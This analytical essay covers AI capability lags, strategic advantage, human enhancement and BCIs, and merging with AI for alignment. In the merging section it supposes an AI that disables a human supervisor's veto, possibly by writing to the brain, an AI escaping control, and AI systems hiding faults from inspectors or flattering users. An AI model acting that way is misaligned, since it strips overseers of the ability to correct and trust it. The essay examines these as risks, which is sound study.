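The best data on how long AI capabilities take to spread come from Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone with enough computers can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and around 7 points.

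Open models now catch up with closed ones much faster than they did at first. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

The two 2026 figures, a four-month lag and an 8-point gap, seem inconsistent. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate four months of progress would be under 5 points. One possible explanation is that the best score rises in jumps when developers release new models. Suppose the best closed score rises from 140 to 150 in January, and an open model scores 142 in May. The open model reaches 142 only four months after closed models first passed it, but is 8 points behind the best closed model. A period of unusually fast progress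 in closed models would have a similar effect.

The top place on the index has also changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, so it gains only about 2 points in seven weeks. GPT-4 had held the top place for roughly a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that no later model has led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

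Even as companies compete with one another, their country can hold a steadier lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

These estimates could all understate the lag, because they rely heavily on public tests that developers can prepare for. On private tests, the gap between open and closed models appears to be almost twice as long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

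### A model's lead is not a person's lead

In the copying model's terms, closed models have a small lead over open ones. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lag makes the leader twice as capable. But ratios of scores on the index aren't meaningful, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

The index also leaves out the time people need to learn a new tool. Developers at the software company described earlier needed roughly nine months of practice to double their output, more than five times as long as a model typically stays at the top of the index. A firm with a well-organized staff and last winter's model could easily do better than one that has just bought the newest model.

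The lag between closed and open models doesn't delay access for most people, since they can subscribe to a closed model on the day it comes out. The lag matters more to those the developer won't serve, or who need a copy that nobody can take away. A bank gains no lead over its competitors from a closed model they can all buy, however far it is ahead of open ones.

Epoch's data probably understate the advantage of AI developers' own staff. Its ranking can include a model only once outsiders have tested it, but the developer's staff may have been using it for months by then. If staff use a model for three months before release, and open models match it four months after release, the public gets an equivalent open model seven months after the staff first had theirs.

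### Turning a short lead into a long one

Computing power is harder to copy than ideas. A competitor can learn a training method from a published paper or a departing employee, but it can't use a chip that is running in someone else's data center. Suppose the leader trains a model in two months and a rival learns the exact method after four months. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the rival would need another 20 months to repeat the work, and by then the leader would have moved on to a newer model.

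Secrecy lengthens the lag and lets the leader use a capability before anyone can respond. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Partners in its Project Glasswing had been using it to find and fix faults before the public had access to the model. *The Epoch Brief* counts around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The partners' repairs helped other people too, but a group that kept the faults secret could have used the same head start to break into systems.

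A leader can also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. If an investor with a better AI earns an extra 1 per cent a week for seven weeks, until everyone else has the same system, she ends up about 7 per cent richer than she would have been. She keeps that lead if her later returns match everyone else's. Similarly, European states used a lead in ships and firearms to seize territory in the Americas, and the colonists' descendants kept most of it long after these technologies had spread.

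Law can protect a lead for longer than technology does. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, compared with the four-month lag between closed and open models. Leading companies can also lobby for licensing rules that are too expensive for newcomers. But governments can shorten a lead by breaking up a monopoly or requiring a company to license its technology to competitors.

### Decisive strategic advantage

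In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In his account, this depends on how the gap between competing projects compares with the length of the transition to superintelligence. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, but if it takes days, the first project may finish before the second starts.

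In the copying model, the same lag gives the leader a larger advantage when capability grows faster. With a 16-week lag and capability that doubles every 16 weeks, the leader is twice as capable as its closest rival, which is rarely enough to conquer it. If capability briefly doubled every two weeks, the same lag would make the leader 256 times as capable.

Even a leader that far ahead might not be able to dominate others. The United States did not take over the world when it had the only nuclear weapons, from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. After designing a new weapon, a leader would still have to mine the materials, build the factories and train the crews, which might give rivals enough time to steal the design or form an alliance. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a country that is far behind in everything else can still deter an invasion if a few of its warheads would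 survive a first strike.

A country might gain dominance through faster economic growth, without invading anyone. Suppose it starts with a fifth of the world's output and grows by 10 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. After about 42 years it would produce four-fifths of the world's output. If it grew by 30 per cent a year, this would take about 12 years. Nuclear deterrence does little to prevent this kind of takeover. But other countries would have to fail to copy the fast-growing country for the whole period, and the lags measured so far are months.

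Human enhancement seems unlikely to produce this kind of advantage. A few thousand enhanced people are separate agents, and some might change sides, sell what they know or disagree about what to do. Any work still done at human speed would also limit their progress. An autonomous AI that could copy itself would have neither limitation, so the scenario is more plausible for such an AI or its owner than for people who think with its help.

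### The pressure to adopt

Even a lead that isn't decisive can frighten the people who lack it. Suppose two rival countries are deciding whether to enhance their soldiers. Enhancement has a cost *c* in money and health, and a benefit *b*, such as fewer accidents, that doesn't depend on what the other country does. A country that enhances alone also gains a military advantage *s*, and its rival loses the same amount. If both enhance, the advantages cancel out.

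With *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and *s* = 4, the payoffs are as follows, with country A's given first.

| | B refrains | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A enhances | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

A does better by enhancing whether B refrains (2 instead of 0) or enhances (−2 instead of −4). The same is true for B, so both enhance and end up worse off than if neither had. This prisoner's dilemma arises whenever *b* < *c* < *b* + *s*. If *b* rises from 1 to 5, each country gets 2 when both enhance, so both end up better off. The harm therefore depends on how much of the benefit is positional.

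Something similar can happen at work. Bostrom and Sandberg mention a suggestion that many passengers and patients would prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff took drugs to stay alert. Employees who refused might then struggle to find jobs, even if no law required the drugs. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to literacy, which schools enforce directly and the labor market enforces indirectly, and which hardly anyone regards as oppressive. The comparison works well for a chatbot, which workers can stop using at the end of a shift. It works less well for an implant, which, unlike literacy, requires surgery and depends on technology that its owner can withdraw.

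Countries could escape the dilemma by agreeing to refrain, if each could check that the others complied. Checking would be very hard for software, because an officer's laptop looks the same with or without an AI. Inspectors could in principle detect surgical implants more easily, so a ban on implants might be easier to enforce.

Defence planners have already set out roughly the reasoning behind the payoff table. *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, published in 2021 by the British defence ministry's concepts centre and the German armed forces' planning office, proposes treating a person as a military platform, like a ship or an aircraft. It also warns that national interest, rather than ethical argument, may decide whether countries use augmentation, because those that hold back could lose influence and security to those that don't.

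The French defence ministry's ethics committee approved research on augmented soldiers in December 2020 but set limits, for example on changes that would affect a soldier's free will or return to civilian life. Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said France had no plans for invasive augmentation but that not everybody shared its scruples. In the United States, the defence department study *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (2019) judged that direct links that send data to and from the brain would be feasible by 2050 or earlier.

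These papers are evidence of interest rather than capability. A more concrete American project recorded analysts' brain activity through the scalp as they viewed satellite images in rapid succession, and used their brain responses to flag images that might contain a target. This reportedly made the analysts about ten times as fast with no loss of accuracy. But the task was unusually well suited to the method, and image-recognition software could now do much of the work without an analyst.

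### Could brain-computer interfaces make a dictatorship permanent?

The leads described so far are over outsiders, but a government could also use technology to protect its power over its own citizens. Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs could help a totalitarian state do this so effectively that it would never fall.

A device that reads brain activity could expose opponents who now hide their views, for example by detecting anger whenever they thought about the ruler. A device that also writes to the brain could cause pain in response to such thoughts, or suppress the anger so that opposition never formed. The regime could make captured rebels loyal and send them to find their friends. Rafferty thinks the regime could last indefinitely, because revolts and coups would be ruled out and nuclear weapons would discourage invasion.

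If BCIs stopped dictatorships from becoming free, democracy could disappear even if no dictatorship conquered its neighbors. At present, some democracies collapse and some dictatorships become free. Suppose 1 per cent of each do so every year. About half of all countries would then end up as democracies. If dictatorships stopped becoming free, half of today's democracies would be gone in 69 years, and eventually there would be none. Even if dictatorships still became free at a tenth of the earlier rate, only about 9 per cent of countries would end up as democracies.

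*A new x-risk factor* (Rafferty, 2020), an earlier online forum version of the journal article, gives probabilities that the article does not include. Rafferty multiplies five estimates for the next 100 years, once with numbers he considers very conservative and once with less conservative ones.

| Step | Conservative (%) | Less conservative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BCIs capable of this are developed and become popular | 70 | 85 |
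| Some country uses them to control its population | 30 | 70 |
| Totalitarian rule spreads to all major powers | 5 | 10 |
| It reaches everyone | 90 | 95 |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90 | 95 |
| All five | 0.85 | 5.4 |

Rafferty compares the result with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the same period. He is moderately confident that his figures are right to within a factor of ten.

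The 70 per cent looks too high to be a lower bound. Rafferty reached it by assuming that these devices would be easier to build than human-level AI, for which a 2011 survey had given a 50 per cent chance by 2100. Since then AI has improved enormously, but no one has written a thought into a brain. He also cites a survey in which 86 per cent of BCI researchers expected devices for healthy users to be on sale within ten years. The attention headbands in Chinese schools would arguably fulfil that prediction, but they couldn't control anyone. Because the estimates are multiplied together, cutting the first to 7 per cent would cut the conservative total to less than 0.1 per cent.

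A more basic objection is that the argument assumes a BCI that is cheap, reads and writes in fine detail, and is already in mass use. Medical regulators might restrict implants to patients, and military versions might cost too much for a whole population. Rafferty's second step requires a government to control roughly 20 per cent of its people, which in a country of 50 million means ten million operations. A thousand surgical robots, each treating ten people a day, would need almost three years, long enough for people to notice. A government could avoid this problem by persuading citizens to buy the devices for their own reasons, and Rafferty expects the medical and economic benefits to encourage them to do so.

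If complex ideas vary from brain to brain much more than movements do, the police might also have to adjust the software for each citizen and readjust it as that person changed. Someone who felt pain whenever they thought about resistance might learn to think about it in a form the software didn't recognize.

Rafferty considers several defences, including bans, steering consumers toward non-surgical devices that only read brain activity, and disabling implants by hacking them or using an electromagnetic pulse. He is not confident in any of them. Emergency powers can override a ban, and a good non-surgical device might increase demand for a better surgical one. Export controls would also be difficult, because BCIs need no rare material comparable to enriched uranium.

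Free countries might also use the technology. Soldiers could swear to defend the constitution while a device checked that they meant it, which would make a coup harder to organize. Leaders who had signed a weapons treaty could declare under the same test that they had no secret program. This would make the kind of agreement missing from the payoff table much easier to reach, as long as both governments trusted whoever built the device.

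## Would enhancement help people keep control of advanced AI?

Some advocates want enhancement to help people keep control of AI, rather than to give some people a lead over others. They expect AI to become more capable than anyone, and fear that people will then be unable to correct it or switch it off. Making an AI reliably pursue what people want is known as the alignment problem. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could match people at most mental work and might then improve itself well beyond them.

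### The argument for merging

Sam Altman gave the best-known version of the argument in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate, so people and machines should become a single team whose members care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and said it could involve electrodes in the brain or just everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun with phones and social media.

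Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why article *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* describes Elon Musk's reasons for pursuing Neuralink. Musk expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, after which a small group might monopolize it or the AI might escape control. He had tried warning people but decided it made no difference, so he set out to influence how AI developed. He chose implants because he thought genetics would be too slow. Musk told Urban that devices for people without disabilities were about eight to ten years away, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for patients. That period ends in 2027, and Neuralink's implants are still available only to trial participants.

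The policy writer Dean Ball made a milder case in *Humanity's Next Leap* (Hyperdimensional, early 2024). He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with the information and complexity that AI will produce, though headsets, earphones or better software might be enough. Ball admits nobody knows whether any of this would let people keep pace. He also worries that people who merge will outcompete those who don't, and that governments will have to protect anyone who opts out. The idea of merging is still influential. *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes Altman's essay as setting a standard that many have come to embrace.

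Altman's argument works only if humans and AI would come into conflict as separate species, merging would prevent that conflict, and people can merge with AI before they lose control of it.

The first premise is plausible but not certain. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, which an AI doesn't automatically have. But an AI with an ambitious goal could compete with people for electricity, land or computers even if it didn't care about dominance.

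The second premise is weaker, because a connection doesn't give the two sides the same goals. Business partners who share an office can still cheat each other. Altman's team is safe because its members care about everyone's well-being, but building an AI that cares about this too is the alignment problem. If engineers could solve it, the AI would be safe on a separate computer, and if they couldn't, an implant would give an untrustworthy system access to someone's brain.

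*We have to Upgrade*, a forum post from March 2023, put rough numbers on the third premise. It estimated that people would keep control for about six more years and that a substantial upgrade to the human mind was about 15 years away, which would be about nine years too late. The post concluded that more people should work on brain-computer interfaces, but one commenter saw essentially no chance of an upgrade within 15 years and thought that even 30 would take radical breakthroughs.

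The researcher Carl Shulman (2023), in a comment on the post, argued that enhanced people could keep up with AGI for at most a few weeks or months, because AI would keep improving quickly while their brains stayed much the same. An advanced AI might invent better enhancements, but people would then depend on it to design changes to their brains.

### Objections to merging

The most thorough collection of objections comes from a pseudonymous writer, niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. niplav could find no public explanation of what merging with an AI would mean, and so tried to work out some possibilities:

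- A person could rate possible outcomes through an implant, and the AI would look for ways to bring about the ones rated highest. However, the brain probably has no clear record of what a person ultimately wants that is separate from their habits and short-term aims.
- A person could take over the part of the AI's work most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave short-term planning to the machine.
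- A person could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and stop it when something looked suspicious, or overrule its decisions directly.

People could do all of these with a screen and keyboard, only more slowly. niplav therefore regards most proposals for merging as proposals for faster interaction. If a link makes a supervisor twice as effective and the AI then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. More generally, if a link multiplies the supervisor's effectiveness by *b*, and the difficulty of supervising the AI doubles every *D* months, the link buys

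*D* × log₂(*b*) months.

If AI's abilities double every four months, they would cancel out a twofold improvement in human abilities in four months and a tenfold improvement in about 13. This may be too pessimistic, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A completed sudoku takes only a minute or two to check, however hard it was to solve. But many decisions are harder to check. For example, a supervisor may have no quick way to tell whether a plan for a country's electricity grid contains a hidden flaw.

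The human could also become the slow part of the pair. Once an AI is better than people at most of a task, a company that waits for a person to approve each step may lose business to one that doesn't. Ball's point about competition therefore applies to merged people too, since the competition that leads people to merge with an AI could later lead their employers to use the AI without them. A law could require human approval, but unless it also bound foreign competitors, they would gain an advantage.

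The most alarming objection is that an AI with different goals from its user's would have a reason to remove the user's influence. For example, an AI whose goal is to maximize a factory's output might be linked to a manager who blocks one in ten of its plans because they are dangerous. Disabling the manager's veto would increase production. An implant might make the veto easier to disable, particularly if it could write to the brain. niplav points out that people have long experience of resisting manipulation through speech, but that the brain did not evolve to resist interference with its neurons. An implant that only read brain activity would avoid this danger, though the AI might still learn more about how to manipulate its user.

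niplav's essay assumes that AI systems are maximizers, meaning that they pursue a fixed goal as far as they can. The argument about removing the human depends on this more than any of the others. If the factory's AI aimed for 1,000 units a day and was content once it reached them, the manager would be an obstacle only on days when his vetoes kept it below 1,000. If it had learned to accept his decisions, it would have no reason to disable the veto at all. niplav accepts that merging might help with an AI that wasn't a maximizer, but says that describing such an AI precisely is an unsolved problem.

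The other objections apply even if the AI isn't a maximizer. A faster link gives only a temporary gain if the AI keeps improving, and a slow human can lose customers to an AI with no ambitions of its own. Anyone with bad intentions who controls the device, such as a human hacker, could interfere with the brain.

Enhancement would also be available to the people building more powerful AI. Suppose safety researchers need 20 years to solve alignment and AI developers need ten to build AGI. If an implant makes both groups work twice as fast, AGI arrives in five years and alignment is solved in ten. The gap narrows from ten years to five, but AGI still comes first. An implant that only safety researchers could use might change the order, but they would have to keep everyone else from getting it.

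After this review, niplav was slightly more favorable to BCI research than before, but still thought other safety work was a better use of effort. Shulman suggested using BCIs for the kind of treaty check described earlier, applied to an AGI treaty between the United States and China. That would strengthen human control without requiring anyone to keep up with the AI.

### Making people clever enough to solve alignment

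A separate proposal is to make some people much more intelligent, mostly by biological means, so that they can solve the alignment problem themselves. Its advocates call this human intelligence amplification, but they mean something closer to improving the brain itself than to the machine aids that Licklider and Engelbart had in mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, support human enhancement as a way to help keep advanced AI under control. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's researchers to alchemists who believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Alchemists could fail repeatedly without killing everybody, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superintelligence would leave no second chance. Researchers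 would therefore need to know whether their solution is correct before they try it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein could recognize their own errors well enough to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to rely on AI to work out how to control advanced AI, because an AI able to do that would be capable enough to be dangerous, and people couldn't check its solution. Enhanced humans would still have human emotions and motives. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a small group of enhanced people might try to seize power, and would reduce the risk by choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and putting them in a well-designed institution.

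Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives several more reasons to expect more intelligent people to reduce the risk from AI. One is the "reversal test", which he takes from Bostrom. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were the safest level, so making them more intelligent would probably help.

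But his first step is doubtful, because people too unintelligent to build computers would be in no danger from AI. Whether a small reduction in intelligence would help is less clear, but we can't settle the matter with a test whose starting point is open to dispute.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhanced people could cure diseases and make society richer, which would remove much of the reason for taking a risk on AGI, though he later wrote that this effect was presumably not very large. Companies also want AI because it might be cheap, tireless and easy to copy, unlike a brilliant person.

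He also made the opposite case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. More intelligence would most help work that is held up by a shortage of difficult ideas, such as theoretical research on how to build AGI. Regulating AGI may depend more on explaining the danger to politicians, negotiating, and waiting for people to change their minds. Enhancement could therefore speed up dangerous research more than regulation. Benson-Tilsen thinks access to enhancement should be general and that restricting it would probably be infeasible anyway, so it would be hard to avoid this problem by choosing who gets enhanced. That conflicts with the safeguards Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which depend on selecting the right people.

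The work has attracted little money so far. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which finances work on risks to humanity, held a grant round for human self-enhancement and empowerment, and planned to give out $2 million to $4 million. Benson-Tilsen, one of the people recommending grants, favored projects working toward genetic enhancement of future children, and said it wasn't clear how brain implants could greatly increase intelligence. Software tools could also qualify, but he would want strong evidence that they worked.

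### Is there enough time?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement can't win a race against AI companies. They say enhanced researchers might need years or decades, and that governments would have to stop the race to superintelligence first. Yudkowsky says in a comment quoted under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that even 30 to 50 years of hard work wouldn't be enough for civilization as it stands.

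Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful that enhancement could matter without a halt. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, he concedes that enhancing future children is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. He argues that it is still worth pursuing because AGI might take much longer. He assumes a fixed chance *h* that AGI arrives in any given year, which makes the chance that it hasn't arrived after *n* years (1 − *h*)^*n*. If extra effort lets enhanced people make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, the reduction in risk is

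(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50.

This is the chance that AGI would have arrived during the ten years saved. The table includes his two examples and a more pessimistic one.

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Chance of no AGI by year 50 | Reduction in risk from ten years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

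Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be very valuable. But the calculation assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had a one-in-four chance of success, the first figure would fall to 1.3 points and the second to about a quarter of a point. The benefit also nearly disappears for someone who expects AGI soon, as the last row shows.

A long pause in AI development would improve the odds much more than faster progress in genetics would. If governments stopped progress toward AGI for 40 years, the chance of reaching year 40 safely would be close to 100 per cent, rather than 12.9 or 1.5 per cent. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a pause is a top priority and sees enhancement as a way to use the time it would provide.

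He also doubts that enhancing adults would be much quicker than enhancing future children. Scientists can study genes in the many people who already carry different versions of them. But they have to test a new brain implant by putting it in volunteers and waiting months or years to see whether it makes them smarter, then repeat the process for each improved version.

### Intelligence without better motives

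Cleverer people might also use their intelligence to do harm. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous unless people's moral character improved too. They wrote in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that it is easier to harm than to benefit. Faster scientific progress could allow small groups, or even individuals, to kill millions with biological or nuclear weapons, and any large population will contain a few people who want to.

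Suppose one person in ten million wants to cause a catastrophe. In a world of eight billion, that is 800 people. If one in a thousand of them has the necessary ability, there is probably no more than one capable attacker. If enhancement raises that share to one in ten, there are 80 capable attackers, even though no one has become more malicious.

Persson and Savulescu also blame ordinary moral failings. According to *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, these include caring much more about the near future than the distant one, and more about family and friends than about strangers. Such failings could lead AI companies to harm everyone, even if nobody wanted a catastrophe. For example, a manager might release an unsafe system because a competitor is about to release one and his staff would otherwise lose their jobs.

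Persson and Savulescu recommend research into drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to make people more altruistic and fair, since moral education alone probably won't be enough. John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, replied that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, because people need to understand the consequences of their actions. He also regards greater intelligence as the best defense against disaster. A more intelligent population might include more people able to design a virus, but also more who could design a vaccine.

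Putting moral enhancement first would create practical problems too. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, point out that holding back cognitive enhancement could delay moral enhancement, since scientists would have to invent it. *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, adds that the people designing the program and deciding what counts as improvement would have the same moral faults it was meant to correct.

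Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that causing harm is easier than helping, but they reach opposite conclusions about enhancement. Benson-Tilsen argues that good outcomes need more intelligence because they are harder to achieve, so extra intelligence should help good projects more than bad ones. This argument is most convincing when people can already cause the harm. For example, arsonists don't need more intelligence to burn down buildings, but better engineers could help a town make its buildings fireproof. Persson and Savulescu are more convincing about harms that are still slightly too difficult for the people who want to cause them, which may include making a new disease.

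Unaligned AGI seems closer to the second case, because no one yet knows how to build it and a few more good ideas might be enough. Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter AI researchers would be quicker to see the danger and stop. niplav notes that most people who work on making AI more capable are already very intelligent but continue anyway. Either greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead people to see the danger and stop, or these researchers have considered the argument and disagree with it.

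### AI tools for better judgment

People can already use AI systems to help them judge evidence and make decisions, without having surgery or waiting for a new generation to grow up. These systems could help a regulator find weak points in a company's safety claims, or help governments understand what each side needs from a treaty. Several experiments have tested parts of this.

The experiment most relevant to supervising AI is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. Two AI models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A human judge who couldn't read the story then chose between the answers. Judges were correct 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. This shows that people can sometimes get the right answer from systems that have more information than they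 do, even when one of those systems is arguing for the wrong one.

AI can also improve forecasts, which people need when deciding how much risk to take. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues found that people with access to a strong language model made forecasts about 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than people with a weaker one. But in the main analysis, the version of the assistant designed to forecast well helped about as much as a version instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. People may have benefited from having to think the question through with an assistant, whatever the quality of its advice.

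Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator for group decisions in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on political questions. The AI drafted a statement for the whole group, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. Such a mediator could be valuable in negotiations over AI. But people can agree on something false, and the experiment did not measure whether groups reached better decisions.

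These tools could also make a group's judgment worse by giving all its members the same errors. Suppose a committee of 11 people votes on whether an AI system is safe to release. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If they all follow the same AI adviser, which is right 80 per cent of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the committee is right only 80 per cent of the time. Members could keep most of the benefit of having 11 people by recording their own opinions before they consult the AI, or by using advisers from different developers.

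In the debate experiment, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often the judges were fooled. No one has a similar set of known answers about whether a new kind of AI is safe. The earlier trials with doctors also suggest that an AI may agree with its user's mistakes, so a regulator who already believed a system was safe might receive well-written arguments for releasing it. One possible test is to plant known faults in AI systems and see whether inspectors with the tools find more of them than inspectors without. The test would have to be repeated with each new generation of AI, because a more capable system might hide its faults in ways the previous tools couldn't detect.

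## What outcomes follow from different combinations of speed, access and stability?

AI tools that improved people's judgment would have very different effects if one government had them than if everybody did. Speed, access and stability each have two values, giving eight combinations. In the table below, enhancement is fast if it transforms what people can do within a few years, and slow if that takes a generation or more. Access is broad if most adults can use a version that makes a real difference to them. The lead belongs to whichever person, firm or country is ahead.

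| Speed | Access | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Broad | Contested | A common tool. Nearly everyone gets it in time, and early users lose their edge. |
| Slow | Broad | Stable | A utility with one owner. Everyone relies on a supplier that no rival can replace. |
| Slow | Narrow | Contested | An expensive specialty. A few firms or families have it and take turns at being ahead. |
| Slow | Narrow | Stable | An entrenched class. The same families stay enhanced for generations. |
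| Fast | Broad | Contested | A general upheaval. Most people's abilities jump, and schools, courts and employers struggle to adjust. |
| Fast | Broad | Stable | Dependence on a leader. Most people improve quickly, but the technology's owner keeps a better version. |
| Fast | Narrow | Contested | A race between states or firms. |
| Fast | Narrow | Stable | Domination by a few. |

### Combinations that are hard to sustain

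A company's lead is hard to keep when access to its product is broad. Competitors can subscribe to a product that has a billion users, study its answers and hire the people who built it. The users are also voters, who can ask for price controls or a public alternative. The company can stay ahead only by keeping something back, such as a better internal version or a large share of the world's computer chips. Broad access can strengthen a lead in data, though, because every new user adds to the company's records.

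Rapid improvement makes broad access harder to sustain. A company can give everyone a new model overnight, but people need months of practice to get the most from it. If an important tool changed completely every four months, people with spare time and employer-paid training would keep up better than a nurse with two jobs. Only some of the people with access would then be able to use the tool well.

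Access is unlikely to stay narrow when competition is slow and open. If three companies sold the same memory implant, each could win customers by cutting its price, and access would widen. Access would stay narrow only if something other than price kept people out, such as a shortage of surgeons or a law that reserved implants for patients.

A race is temporary too, because it ends when somebody wins, the capability spreads, or the racers agree to stop. A common tool and an entrenched class could last much longer. A common tool is hard to take away from everybody, and the people best placed to open up an entrenched class benefit from keeping it closed.

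### Slow, broad and contested: a common tool

Enhancement could become a common tool if suppliers competed and prices fell. Schools and employers would begin to assume everyone had it, much as they now assume everyone can read. Early users would lose their wage advantage, and most of the benefit would pass to customers, patients and the public. Anyone who still lacked the tool would be worse off than before it existed, because jobs and official forms would be designed for people who had it.

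This requires several suppliers, or a version that people can own outright, and enough time for schools to adapt. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous paper under review for a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes such a future, which it calls human-AI symbiosis. It assumes that schools will teach basic skills before pupils start to rely on AI. It also recommends that AI help people formulate problems without taking over their judgments, because human-AI pairs have done poorly on judgment tasks. But those pairs were compared with whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI is better, leaving the judgment to a person makes the result less accurate, so the recommendation needs another justification, such as keeping people in practice.

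An early sign would be a shrinking wage premium for people who know how to use AI. Another would be a narrowing gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. That gap hasn't narrowed so far.

### How printing and reading spread

Literacy is the most encouraging example of a common tool, but it took a very long time to become one. Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Printing depended on new methods of casting type and making ink, which early printers kept as trade secrets, according to Rough Type's *Cities of the page*. The methods soon spread beyond Mainz. By 1500, some 200 of more than 1,000 historic European cities had presses, according to VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*. Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, counts more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities between 1450 and 1600.

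According to an article from LSE, printing was lightly regulated and fell outside the rules of the craft guilds, which probably made it easier to copy. However, trading books between cities was so expensive that many cities had only one printer, who could have no local competitors despite thousands elsewhere in Europe.

Cities that got printing early benefited for a long time. *Information technology and economic change* (Dittmar, 2011) found that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities, though they had no earlier advantage. To check that printers hadn't just chosen promising places, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, which affected when printing arrived but should not otherwise have affected the city's growth.

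If a city of 10,000 people without a press grew by 30 per cent over the century, to 13,000 in 1600, a similar city with a press would have grown by about 48 per cent, to 14,800. Printing had reached many more cities by then, so a head start can have effects that continue after others gain access.

Literacy spread much more slowly than the printing press. *Literacy Rates in Early Modernity* (Hicks, 2025) quotes a figure from the economic historian Robert Allen that fewer than 10 per cent of Europeans were literate in 1500. Our World in Data reports that 61 per cent of men in the English diocese of Norwich couldn't write their names in the late sixteenth century. By 1840 about two-thirds of men and half of women in England were literate. Worldwide, the share of people who can read and write rose from one in ten in 1820 to nine in ten today, according to Our World in Data's topic page on literacy.

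The older figures are rough. Researchers estimated literacy before 1800 from the production of manuscripts and books, according to Our World in Data's *Cross-country literacy rates*. The English figures count people who could sign a document, which is a very low standard. But even large errors would not change the pattern, in which rival printers caught up within decades while literacy took centuries to spread to ordinary people. For most of that time, literacy belonged in one of the table's narrow rows.

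AI has spread much faster than literacy did, reaching about a billion working-age users within four years of ChatGPT's release, partly because people can talk to a chatbot without years of lessons. But people who learned to read kept that ability, and they could still read a printed book after its printer went bankrupt. People with an AI subscription lose access when the subscription ends or the provider shuts down. Everyone might therefore come to use AI without ever having secure access to it, which is the best reason to doubt that AI will follow literacy into the first row.

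### Slow, narrow and stable: an entrenched class

Suppose wealthy families bought an enhancement that raised their earnings, then used the extra money to buy the next version for themselves and their children. Within a generation or two, enhanced people might fill the best-paid professions and set entry standards that only other enhanced people could meet. Everyone else would then find it even harder to afford enhancement.

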